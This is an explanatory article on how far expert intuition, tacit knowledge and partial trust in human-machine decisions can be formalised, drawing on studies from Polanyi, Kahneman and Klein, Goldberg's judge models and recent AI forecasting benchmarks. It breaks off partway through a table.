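# Intuition, insight and partial trust in human-machine decisions, and how far they can be formalised

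## What a joint decision consists of, and what it means to formalise it

A joint decision draws on both a person's judgement and a machine's output. Doctors make such decisions with diagnostic programs, and loan officers make them with credit models. The machine's contribution is already written down as code, but little of the person's is. An experienced doctor may act on an intuition, on a sudden change in how she sees the case, or on partial trust in the program. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all worked on the question of how much of this could be turned into rules or equations, though they often mean different things by it.

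A man arrives at an emergency department after vomiting blood. A diagnostic program takes nine items from his record and returns a 5 per cent probability that he has a serious bleed, low enough for him to go home. The doctor who has examined him believes the bleed is serious and wants to admit him, but she cannot fully say why. Something in his appearance worries her. He has also told her that he has been taking a friend's anti-inflammatory painkillers for weeks, a known cause of stomach bleeding, and the program has no field for that. She also knows that the program has usually been right when the two of them disagreed. This case is invented, but *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied real decisions to admit or discharge patients with this kind of bleeding, alongside a risk score with nine inputs.

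### The parts of the decision

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe a decision of this kind with four yes-or-no variables. X is the truth (the bleed is serious or it is not), H is the human's judgement, A is the machine's output and F is the final decision. A combination rule, c, turns the two opinions into one decision:

F = c(H, A)

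They list four simple rules. The hospital could always side with the doctor, or always with the program. It could treat a bleed as serious only when both call it serious, or whenever either does. The man in the example stays in hospital under the first and last rules and goes home under the other two. An observer who saw only this case could not tell which of the two rules that lead to the same outcome the hospital was following, because they differ only for a patient whom the program flagged and the doctor did not.

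In most hospitals nobody has written the rule down, and the doctor applies it herself. She therefore uses her judgement twice, first to make a diagnosis and then to weigh it against the program's. These are separate skills, and an excellent diagnostician may be bad at noticing when the program is wrong.

Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the doctor and the program cannot, in general, achieve synergy, meaning a joint decision more accurate than either would make alone. To do better, a rule has to respond to the particular case. They therefore let c depend on the situation, and add in a footnote that the situation may have no complete or computational description. So the part of the joint decision that matters most for its accuracy may be hard to write down.

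### Five obstacles to a formal description

A formal description of something is a statement in rules, equations or code from which someone with no other information could compute or predict it. The diagnostic program is such a description by definition. So is a neural network with billions of parameters, because anyone who has the file can run it, even if nobody can read a reason out of the parameters. The doctor's diagnosis has no such description at present, and neither does her way of settling disagreements. This can have five different causes.

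| Obstacle | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The holder cannot put it into words | The doctor sees that a patient is gravely ill and cannot list the signs | Perhaps all her life, though someone else may manage to describe it |
| No one has found a rule for it | No textbook has a rule that reproduces her verdicts on how patients look | Until someone finds one |
| Nobody has recorded the facts it uses | The man mentioned the painkillers only in conversation | Until someone adds a field to the form; for past patients the fact may be lost |
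| There is no agreed way to measure it | A questionnaire and a count of accepted advice give different pictures of her trust in the program | Until researchers settle on a measure |
| No computation could produce it | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running | For good |

The first row describes a limit on one person and leaves open what others could find out about her. The middle three reflect present ignorance or limited resources. Only the last is inherently permanent. Its example comes from mathematics, where Alan Turing proved it in 1936, and whether any human judgement belongs in that row is disputed. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) calls tacit knowledge impossible in principle to write down, but its argument addresses only separate if-then rules and does not exclude other kinds of computation,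 such as a neural network. A doctor's silence about her reasons does not establish that no computation could produce her judgement, since the other four obstacles would lead to the same silence or failure to copy her.

People most often confuse a missing rule with a missing fact. Alur and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that experts may use intuition that is difficult to model, or may have information that the algorithm never receives. More data of the same kind, or a better learning method, might uncover a rule that links the recorded items to the outcome, but neither will reveal the unrecorded painkillers. Once somebody records them, the rule for using them may be trivial. The same gap exists outside medicine. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines college advisers who learn about students' interests, struggles and personalities in regular meetings, while the algorithmic tools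 meant to help them have only administrative data.

### Tacit knowledge and Polanyi's paradox

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in performance but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, developed the idea. Its best-known formulation, "we can know more than we can tell", is in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*. Polanyi (1964) had already set out the examples in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University. People can recognise a face among a million but cannot tell how. Universities spend great effort on practical classes that teach students to identify diseases, because neither words nor pictures fully convey what a disease looks like.

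He explains this in terms of attention. A person seeing an object relies on a great many clues, such as the contractions of the eye muscles, but attends only to the object. If that is right, the doctor cannot list the signs because she was looking at the patient and used the signs only to see him.

Polanyi's two clearest cases also show that knowledge a person cannot put into words may still be possible to formalise. The first is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve on that side, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, yet Polanyi could write it down. His own point was that the rule, though true, does not help a learner who has not absorbed it in practice.

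The other case is an experiment that Lazarus and McCleary published in 1949. They showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Polanyi valued the experiment because it removes the apparent contradiction in knowing what one cannot tell, since one person has the knowledge and another observes that she has it. But the observer had a complete description of what the participant had learned, namely the list of syllables followed by a shock. An expert's inability to state a rule therefore does not mean that no rule exists.

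The labour economist David Autor introduced the term "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 to explain why the tasks that most needed judgement and common sense were the hardest to automate. Programmers had to specify every step in advance, and for many ordinary tasks nobody could state the steps. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that AI has "arguably overcome" the paradox because it learns from examples instead of stated steps. They see a reversal in which "computers now know more than they can tell us", which Autor calls Polanyi's revenge.

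The older reading survives in the press. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026) points readers to a *Forbes* article that cites the paradox to support the claim that AI cannot mimic intuition. That inference assumes that a machine can do only what somebody has managed to explain to it, which is no longer true. The paradox is still sound as a claim about what people can put into words.

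### Trust and reliance

The doctor's attitude to the program is hard to measure. Trust is the attitude of counting on someone or something that could let one down, while reliance is the observable act of following advice, whatever the attitude behind it. A doctor may distrust the program but follow it because the hospital's protocol requires her to, or trust it in general but overrule it in a particular case.

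People can even rely less on the source they trust more. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge and the AI higher on the social side of asking for help. This evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that trust and reliance can diverge but not how often they do.

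Reliance is easier to observe than trust, since anyone with the records can count how often the doctor changed her mind after seeing the program's output. But the count doesn't show whether she was right to change it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments that test whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies with objective measures of this kind. The studies held three different views of what appropriate reliance is, and the reviewers found no consensus on how to measure it. Twenty of the studies had novices as participants, so the findings also may not apply to doctors. All of these difficulties extend to partial trust, which can itself mean several things.

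### Performing, predicting, explaining, measuring

Someone who wants to "formalise" the doctor's judgement might be trying to build a machine that performs her task, build a model that predicts her decisions, explain how she reaches them, or measure some property of her judgement, such as how much it adds to the program's. Researchers and journalists often report success at one of these as if it meant success at the others.

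A machine can perform the doctor's task without predicting her decisions. A program that detected every serious bleed would be a poor model of her because it would disagree with her wherever she was mistaken. Performing a task also doesn't explain how it is done, as Autor's remark about computers shows. Nor is an explanation always enough to perform the task. For example, knowing Polanyi's steering rule doesn't enable someone to ride a bicycle.

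There is now large-scale evidence for prediction without explanation. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, such as scientific papers that reviewers accepted or rejected and stories that readers voted for. They built three kinds of predictor. The first used only checks that a computer can execute. The second added criteria stated in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third learned directly from the texts and the verdicts. In every field, the predictor that learned directly did better than the stated criteria. The criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but as little as 61 per cent in a group of fields that included creative writing and peer review.

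To check whether they had missed the right criteria, Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet seen. If a further round of searching turns up mostly criteria that earlier rounds had already found, few are likely to be missing, and the researchers can put a bound on what the missing ones could add. They still decline to call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they have excluded rival explanations but have not directly shown that tacit knowledge is the right one. Their trained model is a formal description in the sense defined above, since anyone can run it, but it does not explain why a reader prefers one story to another.

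Alur and colleagues devised a test that can detect whether doctors use information missing from a patient's recorded inputs, such as a remark about painkillers or the look of a face, but cannot identify that information. The test pairs patients whose recorded inputs are nearly identical, then repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions at random within each pair. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all of the shuffled ones, the doctors must have used something that the inputs do not contain. The doctors in the emergency department had done so, even though the risk score was arguably more accurate than they were. The test would not detect the skill of a doctor who only read the same nine inputs more cleverly, because her decisions on two identical records would be interchangeable.

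Even a sound measurement of what the doctor knows may not settle whether to consult her. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that extra knowledge has value for a decision only if it could change the action. Suppose that correctly admitting a patient with a serious bleed is worth 5, correctly sending a patient home is worth 1, and either error is worth 0. If p is the probability of a serious bleed, the expected value is 5p for admission and 1 − p for discharge, so admission is better once p exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. The program's figure is 5 per cent. If the doctor's knowledge justifies raising it to 12 per cent, she knows more than the program, but the man should still go home. If it justifies 30 per cent, admission is worth 1.5 and discharge 0.7, so her knowledge has gained 0.8.

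Shah and colleagues found the same effect when five radiologists read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 pairs of reader and condition. With the threshold for action at one half, a radiologist's extra information and its estimated value for the decision tended to rise together in all 25 pairs. With the threshold at five in six, only 7 pairs showed any decision value. Among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, the reader's opinion made no difference to the best action in 97 per cent. The readers, images and model were the same at both thresholds, and only the value assigned to each kind of correct answer changed.

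## Intuition as recognition, and when it can be relied on

An intuition is a judgement someone makes quickly, without being able to state reasons for it at the time. The doctor in the emergency department has one when the man's appearance worries her. She can give reasons for her thought about the painkillers, so it counts as explicit reasoning, however quickly it came to her.

Guessing, habit and emotion are also easy to mistake for intuition. People who guess know they are guessing, while an intuition comes with some sense of being right. A habit, such as washing one's hands before an examination, produces an action and requires no opinion about the patient. Emotion is harder to separate because an intuition can be felt as an emotion, as the doctor's is felt as worry. But she might feel the same worry for a reason unrelated to this man, such as a complaint from a patient she sent home last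 week, and she may be unable to tell the two worries apart.

### Simon's account and the chess masters

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer.

The idea grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. Simon and William Chase proposed in 1973 that the masters were recognising patterns on the board. They estimated that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. With these in memory, a master can find a good move without calculating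 every possible continuation.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for exposing errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for documenting expert skill, endorsed Simon's definition in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The definition matters for formal description because, as they point out, if a skilled intuition is a response to cues, it must be possible in principle to specify those cues, even if the expert does not know what they are. They hold that a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how.

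The same would be true of the doctor's judgement, but this conclusion depends on how well the definition holds. The chess research supports the definition for a game in which every relevant fact is visible on the board, and there is far more to notice about a sick person. Even with an estimate of the number of patterns, we would still have to list them.

### How a fire commander decides

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time for an orderly comparison of options. The researchers expected them to compare only two. In fact the commanders usually thought of just one. Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, and an invented fire shows how it works:

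1. **Recognise.** The commander sees smoke coming from the basement windows of a house and takes it for a kind of fire he knows. A plausible action comes to mind with it, which is to send the crew in through the front door.
2. **Imagine.** He runs through the action in his head and pictures the crew crossing a hall floor that the fire has weakened from below.
3. **Adjust.** He changes the plan so that the crew goes down the outside steps, and imagines that version. If no easy change had worked, he would have turned to the next most plausible action and imagined that instead.
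4. **Act.** As soon as he has a plan that seems to work, he gives the order, without asking whether a better one exists.

Only the recognition is intuitive in the strict sense. The commander imagines the outcome deliberately, and could probably describe afterwards what he pictured.

A programmer could write this loop in a few lines, but it would have to call two other procedures, one that returns a plausible action for any fire and one that predicts how that action will turn out. The model contains neither, so it is not yet a formal description of his judgement, though it does show where the missing parts are.

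Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have since found the same strategy in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. These findings support the sequence of steps, but they are weaker evidence that the decisions are good, because researchers in this tradition mostly identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues.

### Clinicians against simple statistics

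The opposing tradition began with the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The forecast outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The statistical method did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

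Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the formulas' advantage over clinicians to the clinicians' inconsistency. A person who sees the same file twice often reaches different conclusions, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The outcomes in the studies were hard to predict, and the formula was often wrong too, but it did better by applying weak cues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein reject the inference that clinicians are incompetent, because the studies did not show them missing a strong cue that the formula used.

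Kahneman had met the problem himself in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about individual candidates. He named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

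An intuition can be compelling and wrong even when checking it would take seconds. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Shane Frederick found that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got this problem wrong, as did up to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

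The traditions disagreed partly because they judged professionals by different standards. Klein's compared them with the best people in their field, and Meehl's compared them with the best use anyone could make of the data. An experienced clinician who outperforms every novice can still be less accurate than a formula.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein, who expected to disagree on many points but agreed on most, concluded that skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person could observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback. An environment can be valid and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, for example, but skill at recognising favourable bets wins money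 over time.

Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

The emergency doctor may face a milder version of this. When she admits a man with a suspected bleed, she can find out whether she was right. If she sends him home and he collapses, he may end up in another hospital, and she may never hear of it. After twenty years, she could have good intuitions about the patients she admits but untested ones about those she discharges.

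Neither condition depends on how certain the expert feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell from the experience of an intuition whether it is sound. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, and weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another are very consistent. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition, including one's own, by the environment and the person's history of learning that environment. Experts are better at noticing that a case is unusual than at judging whether their intuition is sound, because the first is a fact about the case and not about their own minds.

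An expert's skill may also have limits that neither she nor observers can easily see. For example, an auditor who is excellent with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

### A firefighter, a stock picker and a reviewer of AI output

The fire commander meets both conditions. A building about to collapse very probably shows early signs, and he has attended many fires and talked through many more. His intuition deserves weight at a house fire, but less in a skyscraper where the structural steel has unexpectedly lost its heat protection, because he has had no chance to practise on such fires.

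The stock picker lacks valid cues. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. He gets fast and exact feedback, but practice cannot teach him cues that do not exist. Some stock pickers do well by luck and become sure of their skill. Others have a real skill but apply it too widely, like an analyst who can predict how well a company's products will sell and assumes he can also tell whether its shares are cheap.

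Some people judge the output of an AI model that its maker replaces every few months. A given model may well go wrong in recognisable ways, so valid cues can exist, but reviewers get very little practice at spotting them before a new model arrives. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 outputs a day and later learns the truth about one in ten, and the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In three months, or about 60 working days, she learns the truth about 120 outputs, of which about six were wrong.

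She still knows her subject after the change. A pharmacist, for example, will still notice a dose that looks too high. But her sense of which questions the model gets wrong may be out of date, and she will probably feel as sure of it as before.

General impressions of AI also go out of date. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says that this was probably true at the time, but that the models are now close to the best humans. He works with an AI forecasting company, but tournament results moved in the same direction.

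### Professional forecasters and bots

In the latest contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

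For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, Metaculus calculates the score from the probabilities that the two teams gave to yes:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals had said 60 per cent, a gap of 20.03 points would put the bots at about 49 per cent, and a gap of 0.26 at 59.8.

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Only the best bots kept up with the professionals; a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind them.

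The contest tests explicit reasoning as well as intuition. Metaculus chooses its professionals partly for their record of explaining their forecasts clearly, and in the spring they had three days for each question and could discuss it. The near-tie therefore shows that good bots match the two combined, but not how they compare with intuition alone.

The Metaculus tournament does have both sides forecast the same new questions, which avoids a weakness in another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares current models with people who have exceptional forecasting records but last made predictions for it in 2024. The institute bridges the gap with a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this is a snapshot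 and not a live competitor.

### Which research ideas will work

AI researchers also rely on hunches about which experiments are worth running. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists and a language model could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better in tests. On 45 pairs about language processing, panels of five specialists were right 48.9 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to older papers, was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The difference was only 7 pairs, but the system was right 77 per cent of the time on the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

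The way the model acquired this skill fits the two conditions well. It trained on 6,000 cases with clear and immediate feedback, which is more practice than most researchers could get in a career. Its accuracy was close to chance before training and rose to 77 per cent after training on only the results of past comparisons. Training on written reasoning about those comparisons left it at chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor, since the model had written it before it was good at the task.

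Newer models did well on a related task without special training. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a dataset and three ways of training a neural network on it, then asked which would work best. Leading models chose correctly about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Ten researchers who answered 50 of the questions averaged 51 per cent, and the best scored 66 per cent.

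The models' accuracy varied with the kind of question. When the options differed only in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, leading models were right 85 to 87 per cent of the time. When the options differed only in the network's architecture, most of them were right 58 to 61 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 38 per cent. The best researcher scored 65 per cent on architecture, though probably on fewer than 20 questions. A reviewer who had learned to trust a model on optimisers would be wrong to extend that trust to architecture, and switching to another leading model could reduce accuracy further.

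*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement over whole research projects. Models and 24 human experts worked on the same problems, and a separate AI program wrote all the code, so the contestants only chose experiments and interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, an impression of them formed in the spring would be out of date by the autumn, when they would be about four times as efficient.

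The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. The experts had the advantage here, but anyone could write their method down as a rule.

People still outperform models more clearly when the measure is other people's opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers judged AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which, and the AI proposals fell furthest behind in expected success.

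Neither comparison checks the experts' ratings against results. The experts may see real merit that the models miss, or they may simply share the same tastes. The 77 per cent figure also covers only pairs that researchers had scored far apart, after discussion and with strong confidence. Agreement was 53 per cent before discussion and without that selection.

### What a machine of equal accuracy leaves unwritten

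In all of these contests, someone had already chosen the question and decided what would count as a right answer, so matching an expert's answers does not explain how she came to ask the question. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure the choice of problem. They did hide the scoring method on four of their tasks, and the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

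It also leaves open what she responds to. To test whether a planner knows more than she wrote down, we can compare her forecast of the result with that of someone who has only the written plan. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, did this with AI agents that had designed 415 small experiments. The agents' forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the source paper and the plans, did about as well. Whatever else the agents had picked up during their research made no measurable difference. Kanke did not run the test on people, so it is unknown whether human researchers would have done better than a reader of their plans.

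Equal accuracy doesn't mean the same mistakes either. Suppose the doctor and the program are each right about 80 patients in 100. If they are wrong about the same 20, either could replace the other. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 4 patients and exactly one is right about 32. Always siding with the doctor, or always with the program, gives 80 correct decisions. A rule that picked the right side every time would give 96. Even approximating that rule would require a long record of their disagreements or some idea of what the doctor noticed when she alone was right.

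## How much of an expert's intuition can be recovered

Experts who cannot explain an intuition can still answer questions about particular cases, and their past decisions show how they respond to particular facts. Researchers have used these answers and decisions to write down part of what experts know. Researchers can also test whether an expert knows something that the records do not contain.

### Interviewing the nurses

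Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first explain how they did it when the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked them.

The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding the cues and circumstances that influence a skilled judgement. Their version, the critical decision method, concentrates on real incidents. A general question, such as how to recognise an infected baby, tends to produce a textbook answer or none, so the interviewer asks about one baby on one night and goes through the story several times. The first pass establishes the order of events. On later passes, the interviewer stops at the moments when the nurse changed her mind and asks what she saw or felt, what a newly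 qualified nurse would have missed, and what would have reassured her. A nurse who began with "he just looked wrong" might then recall that the baby was pink at the start of her shift and slightly grey by midnight, and that he had stopped protesting when she moved him.

The interviewer treats the nurse's answers as evidence about the judgement but does not assume they explain it correctly, because people are often wrong about why they made a decision.

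The interviews revealed various cues and patterns, some of which no nursing or medical publication had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on her general training would have misread them. Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new neonatal nurses, which spread widely.

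Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, reports a similar result for necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Experienced nurses thought about the disease and solved problems with it in ways that were not in the nursing textbooks of the time. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, later applied the method to sepsis in adults. They combined it with a procedure for reaching agreement among experts, and used the results to develop simulation training that teaches nursing students to recognise the condition.

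These studies show that experts can leave out a great deal when they describe their own work, but do not measure what share of their knowledge they omit. A researcher would need a complete list of what a nurse knows to compare with her account. The gaps in the textbooks suggest that the problem was not limited to a few nurses who were bad at explaining themselves.

Even a good list of cues falls short of a formal description. A new nurse may learn from it to watch for a change in skin colour, but she still has to learn at the bedside how grey is too grey, and what to conclude when the colour is worrying but the baby is feeding well. Nurses at a second hospital agreed with the cues, so the cues are less likely to be one ward's folklore, but this agreement is weaker evidence than a count of infections caught early.

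### Models that beat the people they copy

Researchers can estimate how much weight an expert gives to each cue without asking her to explain her reasoning. They describe a set of cases in numbers, have her judge each one, and calculate which weighted sum of the numbers comes closest to her judgements. The result is a model of how she judges, which researchers can build without knowing the right answers.

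*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their own judgments. The clinicians had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety. Goldberg modelled each clinician by finding the 11 weights, one for each scale, that best reproduced the clinician's ratings. He then compared the clinician's ratings and the model's with the diagnoses.

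He measured accuracy as a correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical clinician scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models more accurate than the clinician they copied. When he built the models from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

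A model of a clinician's judgments can outperform the clinician because it applies her policy consistently. Inconsistency is also why clinicians do worse than formulas, and Kahneman and Klein consider it the only plausible explanation for the model's advantage.

The study also gives a reason to doubt experts' accounts of how they judge. Users of the questionnaire, including the clinicians in the study, believed that psychosis showed up in complicated patterns across the scales, which adding up the separate scores would miss. Yet a weighted sum of the scores correlated at 0.77 with the typical clinician's ratings. The clinicians may still have looked for patterns, since a sum can imitate a more complicated process, but the sum reproduced most of what they did without using patterns.

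Goldberg describes an earlier experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people a rule about size, shape and colour that no weighted sum could fully express. After long practice, one learner's judgements correlated at 0.84 with the right answers. A weighted sum fitted to his judgements reached 0.89, even though it had the wrong form.

A model of a judge copies her mistakes along with her knowledge. If she gives too much weight to a useless scale, the model will too. The least accurate clinician scored 0.14 and his model only 0.16, whereas a simple formula based on past diagnoses scored 0.44. An organisation with reliable records of outcomes can usually do better by modelling those outcomes than by modelling its experts. Goldberg intended his method for places that lack these records, such as a suicide prevention centre that rarely learns what happens to its callers.

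Averaging was another way to remove noise. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical model and slightly better than a model of the average, which scored 0.33. Averaging reduces the effect of any one clinician's errors but keeps any knowledge the clinicians share, including knowledge that a weighted sum would leave out. The drawback is that 29 people have to judge every case.

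### The lens model equation

The lens model equation separates these influences on accuracy. It is named for the idea that a judge sees the truth only through the cues, as if through a lens.

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Each term is a correlation. The values on the right are for the typical clinician in Goldberg's study.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | How well the judge's ratings match the truth | 0.28 |
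| Re | How well the best weighted sum of the cues matches the truth | 0.46 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues matches the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| G | How well those two weighted sums match each other | 0.68 |
| C | How well the part of the truth that its sum misses matches the part of the ratings that theirs misses | 0.08 |

The first term of the equation is the accuracy the judge gets from the part of her thinking that a weighted sum can reproduce, and the second is the accuracy she gets from everything else. C therefore measures valid knowledge that the linear model misses. Because the predictions of the model of the judge fit its rule perfectly (Rs = 1), the second term is zero and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

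If G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.2, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the second is 0.2 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.086. The judge's accuracy is their sum, 0.59, while her model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the model is more accurate. If C rises to 0.4 and the other values stay the same, the second term doubles to 0.171 and the judge's accuracy rises to 0.675, which is higher than the model's. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.29.

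For the typical clinician, departing from a weighted sum lowered accuracy by about 0.07 through the first half of the equation. C was too small to offset this loss, and the second half added back less than 0.05.

Rs can be low because the judge is erratic or because the judge consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. Asking the judge to rate some cases twice would help distinguish the two explanations. In Goldberg's data, averaging the clinicians' judgments raised Rs from 0.77 to 0.89, which suggests that much of the mismatch was noise.

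C is ambiguous in the same way. Goldberg's clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so a positive C had to come from patterns among those scores. A doctor who has met the patient might also have a positive C because of something the patient told her.

Replacing a judge with a model of her own judgements is called bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combines 35 studies of it, covering 52 tasks from medicine to weather forecasting. The models were more accurate than the judges on 42 of the tasks. The average gain in accuracy was 0.07, but it was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts. The confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so bootstrapping an expert may gain nothing on average.

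The judges clearly beat their models on a few tasks. Clinicians who estimated people's IQ from the results of an inkblot test beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17. Students beat theirs by 0.19 on the same task, so the advantage probably came from something about the task that weighted sums handle badly rather than from clinical experience. Managers of insurance agencies beat their models by 0.08 when predicting which sales staff would succeed.

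A weighted sum is also a very simple model by current standards. A neural network trained on enough of a judge's decisions could learn many of the patterns a sum misses, which would turn part of C into a formal description. It could not learn to use facts missing from its data.

### Testing for knowledge outside the data

Alur and colleagues designed their swapping test, called ExpertTest, to detect knowledge that no model of the recorded data could contain. It tests the following hypothesis, in which Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's decision and X is everything on record about the case:

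Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. Among patients with identical records, knowing the doctor's decision would then not help predict who will need treatment.

Of two hypothetical patients with the same nine recorded values, doctors admitted one, who needed urgent treatment, and sent home the other, who recovered without any. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong, but if the doctors had admitted the wrong patient, a swap would make both right. When both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome, a swap doesn't change the number of correct decisions. If the doctors knew only what was on record, harmful and helpful swaps should be about equally common.

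The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Patients counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. In 1,000 pairs with identical values, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better. If each of those 44 swaps had been equally likely to make the decisions better or worse, the probability of at least 42 making them worse would be less than one in ten billion.

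The same doctors judged 55 per cent of patients correctly, while the Glasgow-Blatchford score, the standard risk score for such bleeding, was correct for 79 per cent at its best cut-off. But the doctors and the score made very different mistakes. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers for 1,000 patients, of whom about 420 needed admission.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Wrongly sent home | Admitted unnecessarily |
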